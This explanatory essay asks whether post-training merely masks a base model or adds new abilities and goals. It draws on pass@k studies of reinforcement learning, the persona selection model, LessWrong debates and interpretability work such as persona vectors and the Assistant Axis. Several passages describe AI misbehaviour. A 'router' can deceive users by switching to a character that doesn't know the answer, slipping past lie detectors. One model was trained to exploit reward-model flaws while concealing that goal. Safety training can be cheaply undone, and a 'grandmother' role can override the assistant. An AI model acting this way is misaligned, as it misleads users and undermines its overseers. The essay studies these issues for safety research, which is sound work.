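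Developers also often drop the penalty, especially when they train models on mathematics and programming. Without it, the ideal model in the example would give the rarer reply every time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an essay on the safety of text predictors, reports little practical difference between an explicit penalty and stopping training early.

A deeper problem with using the formula to argue that post-training adds nothing new is that a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, including proofs and programs far beyond its practical reach. According to the formula, if β is small enough, about 0.05 in this case, post-training will raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion reply to one half. For anyone using the model, that reweighting would be a new ability. It is therefore more useful to ask how rare a good reply was before post-training.

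### Does reinforcement learning draw out abilities or teach them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how rarely models succeed by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their pass@k measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

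"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

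A model can guess a correct final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its attempts contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable within the base model's limits.

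In the same study, however, a model fine-tuned on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Post-training can therefore add abilities when the training examples contain them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that fine-tuning on examples draws out old abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones, since each method can do both.

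*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes what the falling pass@256 scores mean by tracking individual problems instead of the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others that it had solved became unsolvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. The score can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. But failing 256 times does not prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so for some of the newly solvable problems, training may only have made rare successes common.

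The losses also have a plausible explanation. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), they should be concentrated among problems the base model solves only occasionally. If none of the few attempts sampled during training is correct, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it encounters the right one. In such cases reinforcement learning removes an ability the base model had, which the mask metaphor would not lead one to expect.

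The length and type of training also matter. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the outcome as lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts was better than the starting model's best from sixteen, and the agent was ahead at every number of attempts tested. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, because the starting models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. However, Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer training and many-step interaction might be needed to get past the base model.

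Much of what reinforcement learning teaches seems to be how to combine skills the model already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The trained skill carried over to longer chains than any in the training set, but since both versions had gone through reinforcement learning, the comparison does not establish what the base models could have done with hundreds of attempts.

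*Primitives and Paths* (2026) builds on results like this and proposes measuring two things in a base model before training: whether it ever produces complete solutions, and whether it has the separate skills that a solution requires. A model that sometimes solves a problem mainly needs to become more consistent, while one that has the necessary skills but never combines them still has to learn how. This would explain why researchers with different base models and tasks have reached opposite conclusions about the same method. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests a similar pattern with model size, in which reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but mostly makes correct answers easier to sample in a model with 32 billion weights.

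What a model learns in post-training also depends on the reward. If a model is rewarded only for a complete correct answer, and never produces one, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that with accurate rewards for partial progress, training can teach behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. It also found that responses were easier to learn if they were more probable at the start.

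### Measuring what a model learns in bits

Counting attempts only works if a program can check the answers. An alternative is to measure how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this quantity as

EDL = (sum of the losses on each training example just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples),

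where n is the number of training examples. A loss measured in bits is the amount of information someone would need to send to correct the model's prediction.

Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions. It starts by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bits per question. If the loss drops after two examples, the model has absorbed (2 + 98 × 0.1) − (100 × 0.1), or 1.8 bits, which suggests the examples merely indicated which existing skill to use. If the loss falls steadily across all 100 examples, the model has absorbed about 45 bits and has probably learned something from them. If the answers are random, the loss stays at one bit per question and the model absorbs zero bits, however long it trains.

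*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. A single example was sometimes enough to reach much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result based on the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

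Yet some abilities do seem to be new. Marks and colleagues contrast two results from 2025. Guo and others found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training depends on what a model has already learned. Donoway and others fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the skill from scratch. The results are easy to reconcile if post-training can teach new abilities, but much less easily than it can draw out existing ones.

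### What happens to the old behaviour?

A model can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small networks whose workings they could inspect, trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. It usually added a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, that made the ability seem changed or lost. A little further training on a related task revived it. This is the closest thing in the research literature to a literal mask, although the networks were far smaller and simpler than any chatbot.

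*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported something similar in a real language model. The researchers trained GPT-2, an old and small model by then, to prefer inoffensive text over toxic text. Training left the components that promoted toxic words almost unchanged, but shifted the network's activity so that it mostly bypassed them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-2 and three newer models. It found that reduced activity in the toxic components explained at most about a quarter of the improvement, and that the rest came from small shifts across the network's other neurons. This evidence suggests that the toxic components survive training, but that the changes holding them back are spread through the network.

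Similarly, in a study of reasoning, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved a model's arithmetic by changing which outputs it produced, and left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

Further training can also bring back a model's old behaviour. People can often undo a model's safety training at a small fraction of what it cost to create the model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji and colleagues found that when post-trained models are trained further, they tend to lose what they learned in post-training much faster than what they learned in pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the post-training dataset being much smaller, since a model that has to fit both datasets will give up more of its fit to the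 smaller one. If they are right, the effect should weaken as developers spend more on post-training.

"Thin" is therefore a fair description of an assistant's tone and format, some of its restraint, and the effect of short training runs on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. It is less accurate for an agent that has learned over many rounds of training to combine skills in ways its base model almost never did. Marks and colleagues expect the case that post-training only draws out what the base model already has to weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they had not found that assistants became less persona-like during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A model could also gain many new abilities in post-training without gaining aims of its own or containing a hidden agent that uses them.

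## What would it mean for one hidden agent to sit beneath the persona?

When people say that a language model wants something, they may mean only that it reliably brings about some result. Or they may mean that it contains a representation of the result, compares this with how things stand, and chooses its outputs to close the gap. A river has a goal only in the first, behavioural sense, because it reliably reaches the sea but contains no representation of it. A thermostat has a very simple goal in the second, mechanistic sense, because it stores a target temperature, compares it with a reading and switches the heating on or off.

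The difference matters most when circumstances change. An agent that represents its goal and can plan may look for another way to reach it when blocked, whereas a dammed river collects behind the dam. A hidden agent would need a goal of this mechanistic kind.

"It predicts the next token" correctly describes the behaviour of every base model, because training adjusted the model's weights to produce that behaviour. It doesn't follow that the network represents accurate prediction as a goal. A commenter drew this distinction in 2023 under *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, a LessWrong post by the user Robert_AIZI. Robert_AIZI argued that the training program scores the predictions, and that a network in use just calculates probabilities. A model that wanted to predict well could make its job easier by writing monotonous text, in which every token is easy to guess.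 Base models do sometimes get stuck in repetition, but ordinary prediction explains this, since a text that has repeated a line three times will probably repeat it again.

The two senses are easy to confuse. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Colin Fraser writes that Claude is a fake character, that "The Shoggoth is real", and that all the shoggoth wants is to generate text that is statistically likely to please its raters, though he wonders whether "motivations" is the right word. His claim about what the shoggoth wants describes what training selected for, and it would fit a network with no represented goal just as well.

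Besides being represented in the model, a hidden agent's goal must belong to no single character and stay the same whichever character is speaking. The agent must also be able to override the character to pursue that goal. Marks and colleagues define agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred future. They add that agency has no well-established definition and that the concept may not suit language models at all.

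### Why not masks all the way down?

Robert_AIZI's post was partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's tweet about asking to speak to the shoggoth. It compares the search for a model's real identity to a shell game in which the scammer has already removed the ball, so every guess is wrong. Perhaps a language model is a giant pile of masks, some good and some bad, some easy to reach and some hard, and none of them is the true one. A model can play a shoggoth if asked, but that performance is no more authentic than the helpful assistant.

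In the comments, Robert_AIZI asked whether anyone could show a language model working towards one goal across all its characters, which he said would change his mind. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips, for example, might play any number of characters while always nudging the world towards more paperclips, just as a human actor might use every role to become famous. Nobody in the thread produced an example of a language model doing this.

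He also offered a thought experiment. Suppose a superintelligent model becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd. The only goal we could assign to the whole system is "either rule kindly or make paperclips", which is hardly a goal. Both characters might want power, but we could add a third that deletes itself at once, and then the characters would not all share even that goal. The example shows that a very capable network could lack a single goal, but whether real networks lack one is an empirical question.

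Superhuman performance is weak evidence for a hidden agent, though people sometimes infer one from it, because a pile of masks could perform as well. The post gives three ways this could happen. One mask might be brilliant, such as an imitation of the mathematician John von Neumann. The model might use its best mask for each job, or it might average over masks. Suppose the answer to a multiple-choice question could equally well come from a scientist torn between A and B, a doctor torn between A and C, or a poet torn between A and D. Averaging their answers gives A a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth, so the mixture has a clear favorite even though none of its members does. Something in the network still has to do the averaging, however.

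The RLHF Book's *Shoggoths* records a related objection from the essayist Gwern. The user RogerDearnaley had commented that he always took the shoggoth to be masks all the way down. Gwern replied that masks don't think or compute anything, so the acting must happen somewhere else, and it makes more sense to imagine one actor underneath. Most text has a single writer, and on Gwern's account the network tries to infer who that is and imitate them. Deep stacks of masks should be rare because the training text contains few examples of them. This would explain why models struggle to remain a cautious assistant while playing a grandmother whose bedtime story is a recipe for napalm, and why the grandmother role tends to replace the assistant role.

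Gwern is right that the network does all the computing, and that no character does the work of inferring who is speaking. But making that inference does not require wanting anything from the conversation. RogerDearnaley answered that his masks were animated, meaning they could think and plan, and that the only unified thing about the network was that it was constantly inferring which role came next. By this point, he and Gwern disagreed more about the word "mask" than about how a model works.

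Another commenter argued that whatever generates the characters must be at least as capable as the cleverest of them, because it has to weigh many possible characters, decide which details matter and work out what each would do next. On this view, if the characters ever reached human-level general intelligence, the generator would too. Its rules of thumb would then amount to goals, and it would be ideally placed to control any character it played.

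Robert_AIZI offered the laws of physics as a counterexample, since they produce human minds without being intelligent or pursuing anything. The commenter replied that physics wastefully computes every particle, whether or not it matters, whereas a language model has limited computing power and has to reason in abstractions. When asked for evidence, the commenter said there was nothing decisive either way.

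The physics example refutes the general principle that whatever produces a mind must be a mind. The reply is right that a language model, unlike physics, needs compact machinery for deciding what to represent in detail. But video compression software also selects which parts of a picture to store in detail, without having any goals. The argument also risks counting one ability twice. When a model writes a chess master's moves, the skill is in its weights. We can credit that skill to the network or to the character, but it doesn't follow that there are two players. The weakest step is the last one, from rules of thumb to goals, for which the commenter gave no argument.

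The best case for a hidden goal came from the commenter Ronny Fernandez. He imagined an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. People discover that a certain starting arrangement of the balls simulates a creature that wants to conquer the world of balls. With a slight adjustment, the balls instead simulate a creature that wants only one pint of chocolate ice cream. The two creatures have completely different goals, but the agent's goal stays the same throughout.

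This means the variety of a model's characters can't prove that it has no underlying goal. The variety isn't evidence for a hidden agent either, because the balls would look exactly the same if nobody were moving them. An agent that follows Newton's laws perfectly makes no difference to what happens in the world of balls, so it would matter only if it might one day stop following them. Fernandez doubted that the models of 2023 were mind-like enough to have goals and beliefs, but he worried that a much better token predictor might be, and that its goal could be "pretty much anything".

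One contributor noted that the shoggoth doesn't exist most of the time, because nothing runs between the end of a reply and the user's next message. A hidden agent could still exist, but this limits where it could keep its plans. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so an unfinished plan would have to be recoverable from the text so far or from files the model can read.

### When everything counts as a shoggoth

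Several readers replied that a pile of masks is a shoggoth. They argued that a creature made of masks that different contexts activate would be a deeply alien mind, and that Lovecraft's monster could turn out to be almost anything because it is supposed to be beyond understanding. One of them said that a model does have a true nature, which is whatever process turns out to predict the next token.

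Robert_AIZI was happy to accept this as a definition. But every language model contains some process that predicts the next token, so on this definition the claim that there is a shoggoth behind the mask cannot be false. The claim also doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do. Robert_AIZI compared it to calling the laws of physics the true nature of the universe, which is fine as long as no one concludes from it that there must be a God of physics. He thought that people who talk about speaking to the shoggoth mean a single coherent mind. *Hopeful hypothesis the persona jukebox*, a LessWrong post that proposes a jukebox as a better image, also calls the meme very vague about what is behind the mask.

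A commenter under another LessWrong post, *No really it predicts next tokens*, separated the pressure to predict tokens, an "awake shoggoth" with aims of its own, the mask currently speaking, and a second mask behind it. Pretraining tends to remove whatever visibly predicts badly. An awake shoggoth that survived this would probably be the cleverest of the four, but the outer mask controls what the model is doing now, and a mask behind it could survive a change of outer mask. The hidden thing might therefore be another character rather than the kind of hidden agent the drawing suggests.

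### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues gave the debate a more systematic form. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over characters, including many guesses about what an AI assistant might be like. Each example in post-training then counts as evidence about the Assistant. If a training example pairs the request x with the reply y, then

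new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would reply y to x.

Suppose a network gives equal weight to two versions of the Assistant, one that admits ignorance and one that bluffs, and is then trained on an example in which the Assistant admits ignorance. If the honest version would do so 80% of the time and the bluffer 10%, the honest version's share rises from 50% to 89%, and a second such example raises it to 98%. Real training only approximates this arithmetic, but the calculation shows why training on particular replies could change a whole character. Other characters remain available, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper that discusses the theory, describes the Assistant as a privileged persona instead of one fleeting role among many.

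The theory recommends predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues do not claim that this always works. They allow that post-training teaches new skills, that the Assistant varies with context, and that the network sometimes falls out of character. They set out a range of views on whether the Assistant is the source of all goal-pursuit in the system, and leave the question open.

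| View | What has goals? | Does understanding the Assistant suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself, as well as or instead of its characters | No, because the network can override the Assistant |
| Router | The characters and, in a weak sense, the mechanism that chooses among them | No, because the choice of character can serve a goal that none of them has |
| Operating system | Only the characters | Yes, apart from errors and simple filters |
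| Faithful actor | The Assistant and a second character who plays it | Yes, while the second character stays in role |
| Unfaithful actor | The Assistant and a second character who bends the performance | No |
| Author or narrative | An implied author or, arguably, the story itself | No, because the plot can change the Assistant |

The shoggoth and the unfaithful actor are easy to confuse. Marks and colleagues illustrate the latter with an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay mid-play. Inside a model, an unfaithful actor would be a character from the training text with a roughly human psychology, so people could reason about it as they do about other characters. A shoggoth would not be a character, and its goals could be inscrutable. Strange goals alone would not show which of the two was present. As a commenter on the paper observed, the AI that turns everything into paperclips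 is a stock figure of science fiction, so a model has probably learned to play it.

In its strict form, the operating system view holds that a post-trained network is still purely a text predictor. A relaxed form allows small additions, such as a filter that removes sexual content whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues find it somewhat confusing that the view permits such additions while denying that they could ever amount to a new source of goals. The router view proposes something more than a filter but less than a shoggoth.

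On the author view, no character needs to have bad intentions. A network might write the Assistant into a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man is gradually corrupted, or *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a man doesn't know that he is a sleeper agent. Someone could understand the Assistant perfectly at the start of such a story and still be wrong about what it would do later.

The shoggoth that Marks and colleagues describe would arise during post-training. They set aside the possibility that a network is already an agent after pretraining and uses its text predictions as a mask. Fernandez's mover of balls is an agent of this kind.

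### How a system can deceive when no character lies

Suppose a base model has learned two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Marks and colleagues describe two ways the network could learn to do this.

The model could learn a dishonest version of Alice, who knows the results but pretends not to. Or it could learn to switch characters. When asked about an election in 2023, it writes as Alice, who answers correctly. When asked who won a race at the 2024 Olympics, it writes as Bob, who says he doesn't know. Bob is telling the truth, and Alice is never asked. But the system has still misled the user, because its weights contain the answer and it has learned to select a character who doesn't know it.

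The replies could be identical in both cases, so the difference would show only inside the network. A detector trained on the internal signs of a character lying might catch the dishonest Alice but miss Bob, because in his case there is no lie to detect. A commenter on the paper proposed testing this.

A router can also pursue something like a goal. In another example from the paper, developers train a model to keep users engaged. The network learns to keep several personalities available, continually estimate how likely the user is to be bored, and switch when the estimate gets too high. None of the personalities needs to care about engagement. By the mechanistic definition, this router has a goal, like a thermostat, because it compares an internal estimate with a threshold and acts on the result. The Alice and Bob router is less goal-directed because it only reacts to a topic.

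Marks and colleagues see three limits on such a router. It is crude compared with the characters it selects. Because of this, it may not work in situations very unlike its training, and its goal is probably one that people could have predicted from that training. It also has no voice of its own, so there is no face beneath the mask. A commenter asked why routers couldn't become steadily more sophisticated as post-training grows, and do more and more of the network's thinking. Marks and colleagues agreed that they had described only a few points on a spectrum. Another commenter thought it plausible, but far from certain, that a sophisticated enough router would be a shoggoth.

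Someone could also build a router on purpose. Experiments have shown that it is easy to train a model to change character under a given condition, and one reader of the paper strongly suspected that careless reinforcement learning could produce the same result by accident. In the Alice and Bob example, an ordinary request to keep quiet about a subject is enough, without accident or malice. This position is the most useful in the range for anyone worried about deception, because it shows that honest characters don't guarantee an honest system.

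### Why goals might stay within characters

Reinforcement learning can train a network to pursue goals without giving it a character. Networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, and Marks and colleagues describe the agency of those networks as necessarily shoggoth-like. They therefore need a reason to expect language models to be different.

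Part of their answer is that post-training may add little that is new, though they say the extent to which this is true is very poorly understood. The other part is that training can give new aims and beliefs to the machinery a pretrained network already uses to model many kinds of people, which is easier than building a second source of goal-pursuit from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs in different animals instead of growing a new limb beside the old one.

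The training examples also suit a character, since nearly all of them are conversations in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. A commenter who favours the operating system view also expected training to settle on a character that is close to what the network already does and common in its training text. Suppose the training text describes an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. If developers then reward the model for saying it likes the beach, it also becomes more likely to say it likes football, because being John is an easy way to fit the new examples.

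These arguments about what training will probably find easiest depend on a theory that is hard to test. One critic, commenting under the paper, complained that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence. In some experiments, models trained to write insecure code became broadly hostile, and the theory's explanation is that malicious characters write such code. Had the models stayed friendly, the critic argued, the explanation would have been that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. Marks and colleagues replied that the code in question looked blatantly sabotaged, and that only the increase in hostility over the original model needs explaining. The critic conceded that another result, in which training on archaic bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, was harder to explain both ways. He still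 seems right that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence than explanations made afterwards.

### What more reinforcement learning could change

Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training will give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. They also mention jobs for which no character in the training text is a good template, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running hundreds of scattered factories. But each generation of models learns from text about earlier AI assistants, which may give later models a character to build on even in unfamiliar work.

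OpenAI's GPT-4o may be an early case of a model learning behaviour that its pretraining text didn't contain. A commenter suggested that some of its "parasitic" interactions with users had no parallel in that text, and that it had learned a good deal about maximising engagement in post-training. A router could have produced this behaviour, but novels and forums contain many flatterers and clinging friends, so an ordinary character could account for much of it.

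Some of the most pessimistic critics do not predict a second agent. An early commenter on the paper pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which heavy training on long tasks gradually distorts a helpful and honest persona. The model's idea of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing. It first gathers information and resources to be a better assistant, but training erodes the reasoning that connects these habits to helpfulness, because that reasoning takes effort and sometimes gets in the way. The habits remain and become goals in their own right. Marks and colleagues asked whether these goals would belong to the Assistant or to the network. The commenter answered that they would belong to the Assistant throughout, although the distinction would mean less and less as training turned the network into something other than a text predictor.

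The comparison with forelimbs allows for large changes, since a whale's flipper and a bat's wing have the same basic bones as a human arm but look nothing like it. Reuse is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a second agent will appear than to expect the first to remain recognisably human.

Bostock makes a similar argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026). He accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument. In his simplified account, a reasoning model proposes several answers and picks the best, so its character can affect both steps. If a baby is between a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly character won't propose kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea after considering the result. But the training text contains no real superintelligence, and a superintelligent model would face choices involving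 concepts that no human character has had. Its values would have to be extended somehow, and Bostock expects that extending them through endless programming and mathematics problems would give a different result from the one people would reach by reflecting and growing wiser.

A commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no kind superhuman example to follow either, so the difficulty isn't special to language models. Another expected the motives that training reinforces to persist as a model becomes more capable, without changing suddenly at superintelligence. In a discussion under *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, people disagreed about the same question using the example of Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who might make a bad god. One participant hoped to extend Finch's values and way of reasoning instead of copying his actions.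 The post's author was pessimistic about this in the long run.

In Bostock's scenario, the Assistant itself goes wrong, and nothing behind it needs to. The drawing doesn't show this danger, which is as serious as any it does suggest. A persona might even come to control the network. A participant in the jukebox discussion thought this could happen if a model could run arbitrary commands and rewrite its own weights, but not if it were sealed in a box.

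A corrupted Assistant and a shoggoth could both seek power or cheat on tests, as Marks and colleagues point out, so neither behavior alone would show which of the two was responsible. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find out whether the same goal persists when the model writes as someone else, and whether the network represents that goal separately from any character.

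## What do experiments find beneath the persona?

Researchers can now partly trace how a language model produces a particular word, so they can look for a hidden agent inside the network as well as argue about whether one is likely.

### Many mechanisms at once

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces its answers. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they checked it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the real model and seeing whether its answer changed as expected from the graph.

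To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and a kind of memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a different process. The Assistant's account of what the network is doing can therefore be wrong without any attempt to deceive.

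Mechanisms can also compete. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The format of a conversation, with a user's turn followed by the Assistant's, activates "can't answer" features by default. The unknown name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport, but the push to decline is stronger. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says basketball.

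Boosting the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes made it hedge. But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it decline the Jordan question, so the traced circuit is only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can explain a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had activated the "known answer" features weakly, but enough to suppress a refusal, although the model lacked the answer. This explanation does not require a character that decides to lie. When the prompt lacked the conversation format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", as a base model might.

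Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. This doesn't show that no agent is in control. A person reaching for a cup uses separate brain pathways to judge its colour, locate it and move the hand, and still has aims. A hidden agent in a model could also consist of many circuits, or make use of them.

The tracing method could also miss an agent beneath the persona. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. It does not explain why the model draws on one part of the text rather than another, so it would mostly miss an agent that worked by directing the network's attention.

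The model contains small goals in the mechanistic sense. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, then wrote a line leading to that word. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's planned word with a different one in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70% of the time. But this kind of goal lasts for only one line and is part of writing the poem. It is also consistent with the view that the model is a text predictor, because poets plan their rhymes and a good predictor of poems would have to do something similar.

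### A secret goal planted on purpose

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and others had trained to have a secret goal. Marks and others trained it on fictional documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score replies during RLHF, then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents. One of these was that reward models supposedly give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such a verse about 85% of the time.

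Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for the reward models' flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active in one of 100 cases, a request for a poem. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

The goal was secret, but it belonged to the Assistant rather than a hidden agent, and it was mostly inactive when the Assistant was absent. This is less surprising given that the rewards and penalties came in conversations with the Assistant, and training across many roles might have had a different effect. Even in this model, some behaviour that served the goal did not depend much on it. The model had learned to recommend chocolate for almost any recipe, but ordinary cooking features contributed most to those recommendations.

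### Characters as directions

Researchers can find the internal pattern for a character trait by subtraction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a program that prompts a model to show a trait, prompts it to show the opposite, and compares the activations:

trait vector = (average activation in replies with the trait) − (average activation in replies without it)

In experiments on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for "evil" to a model's activations made it talk about unethical acts. Vectors for flattery and for making up facts also had the expected effects. The patterns these vectors represent were active before the model began its reply, so they could be used to predict which trait it was about to show. According to Marks and colleagues, the "evil" vector breaks down into features such as those for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy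 theories, which also activate on pretraining text that illustrates them. The evil persona thus seems to consist of familiar human parts. But subtracting a vector after training also made a model less capable, so a trait can't be cleanly removed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles and generated 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, consultants and reviewers were towards one end of this direction, and figures such as bards and ghosts were towards the other. The ordinary Assistant was very close to the consultants' end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for all the roles.

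The axis already exists in base models. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activations of their base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often and people with a spiritual purpose less often. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters the network had already learned, and to have added the idea of being an AI later.

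Pushing models away from the Assistant produced varied identities, whereas removing a mask from one creature might reveal the same creature each time. Qwen tended to invent human lives, including that of an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma tended toward nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Prophets, bards and ghosts are at that end of the axis, so this prose may just be what a mixture of them sounds like, though someone might mistake it for the shoggoth's own voice.

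Models also move along the axis without anyone editing their activations. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the Assistant when discussing code, but drifted away when a user was distressed or pressed them about their nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results fit a network that keeps inferring which character suits the text better than they fit an agent with a steady plan to escape its role, although such an agent could also respond to messages.

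Being further from the Assistant was moderately associated with harmful replies, but the role mattered as well. Angels and demons were about equally far away, and the demons were more harmful. Lu and colleagues could limit the drift with a rule called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is a vector of length one along the axis, and h·v measures how Assistant-like the activation is. If h·v is 3 and the minimum τ is 5, the rule adds 2v to h, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is above 5, nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

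This method finds the characters that researchers ask for, so it could miss an agent that was not a character. The main directions for roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary replies. The rest probably reflects topic and grammar, but it may include other things. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on recognising an AI's character, adds that finding something that controls flattery does not establish where a single AI mind begins and ends.

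### Does a model have consistent preferences?

A goal should lead to consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for this, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In one the model receives a pet parrot, and in another AIs gain the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They then gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to match the answers as closely as possible under the formula

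P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

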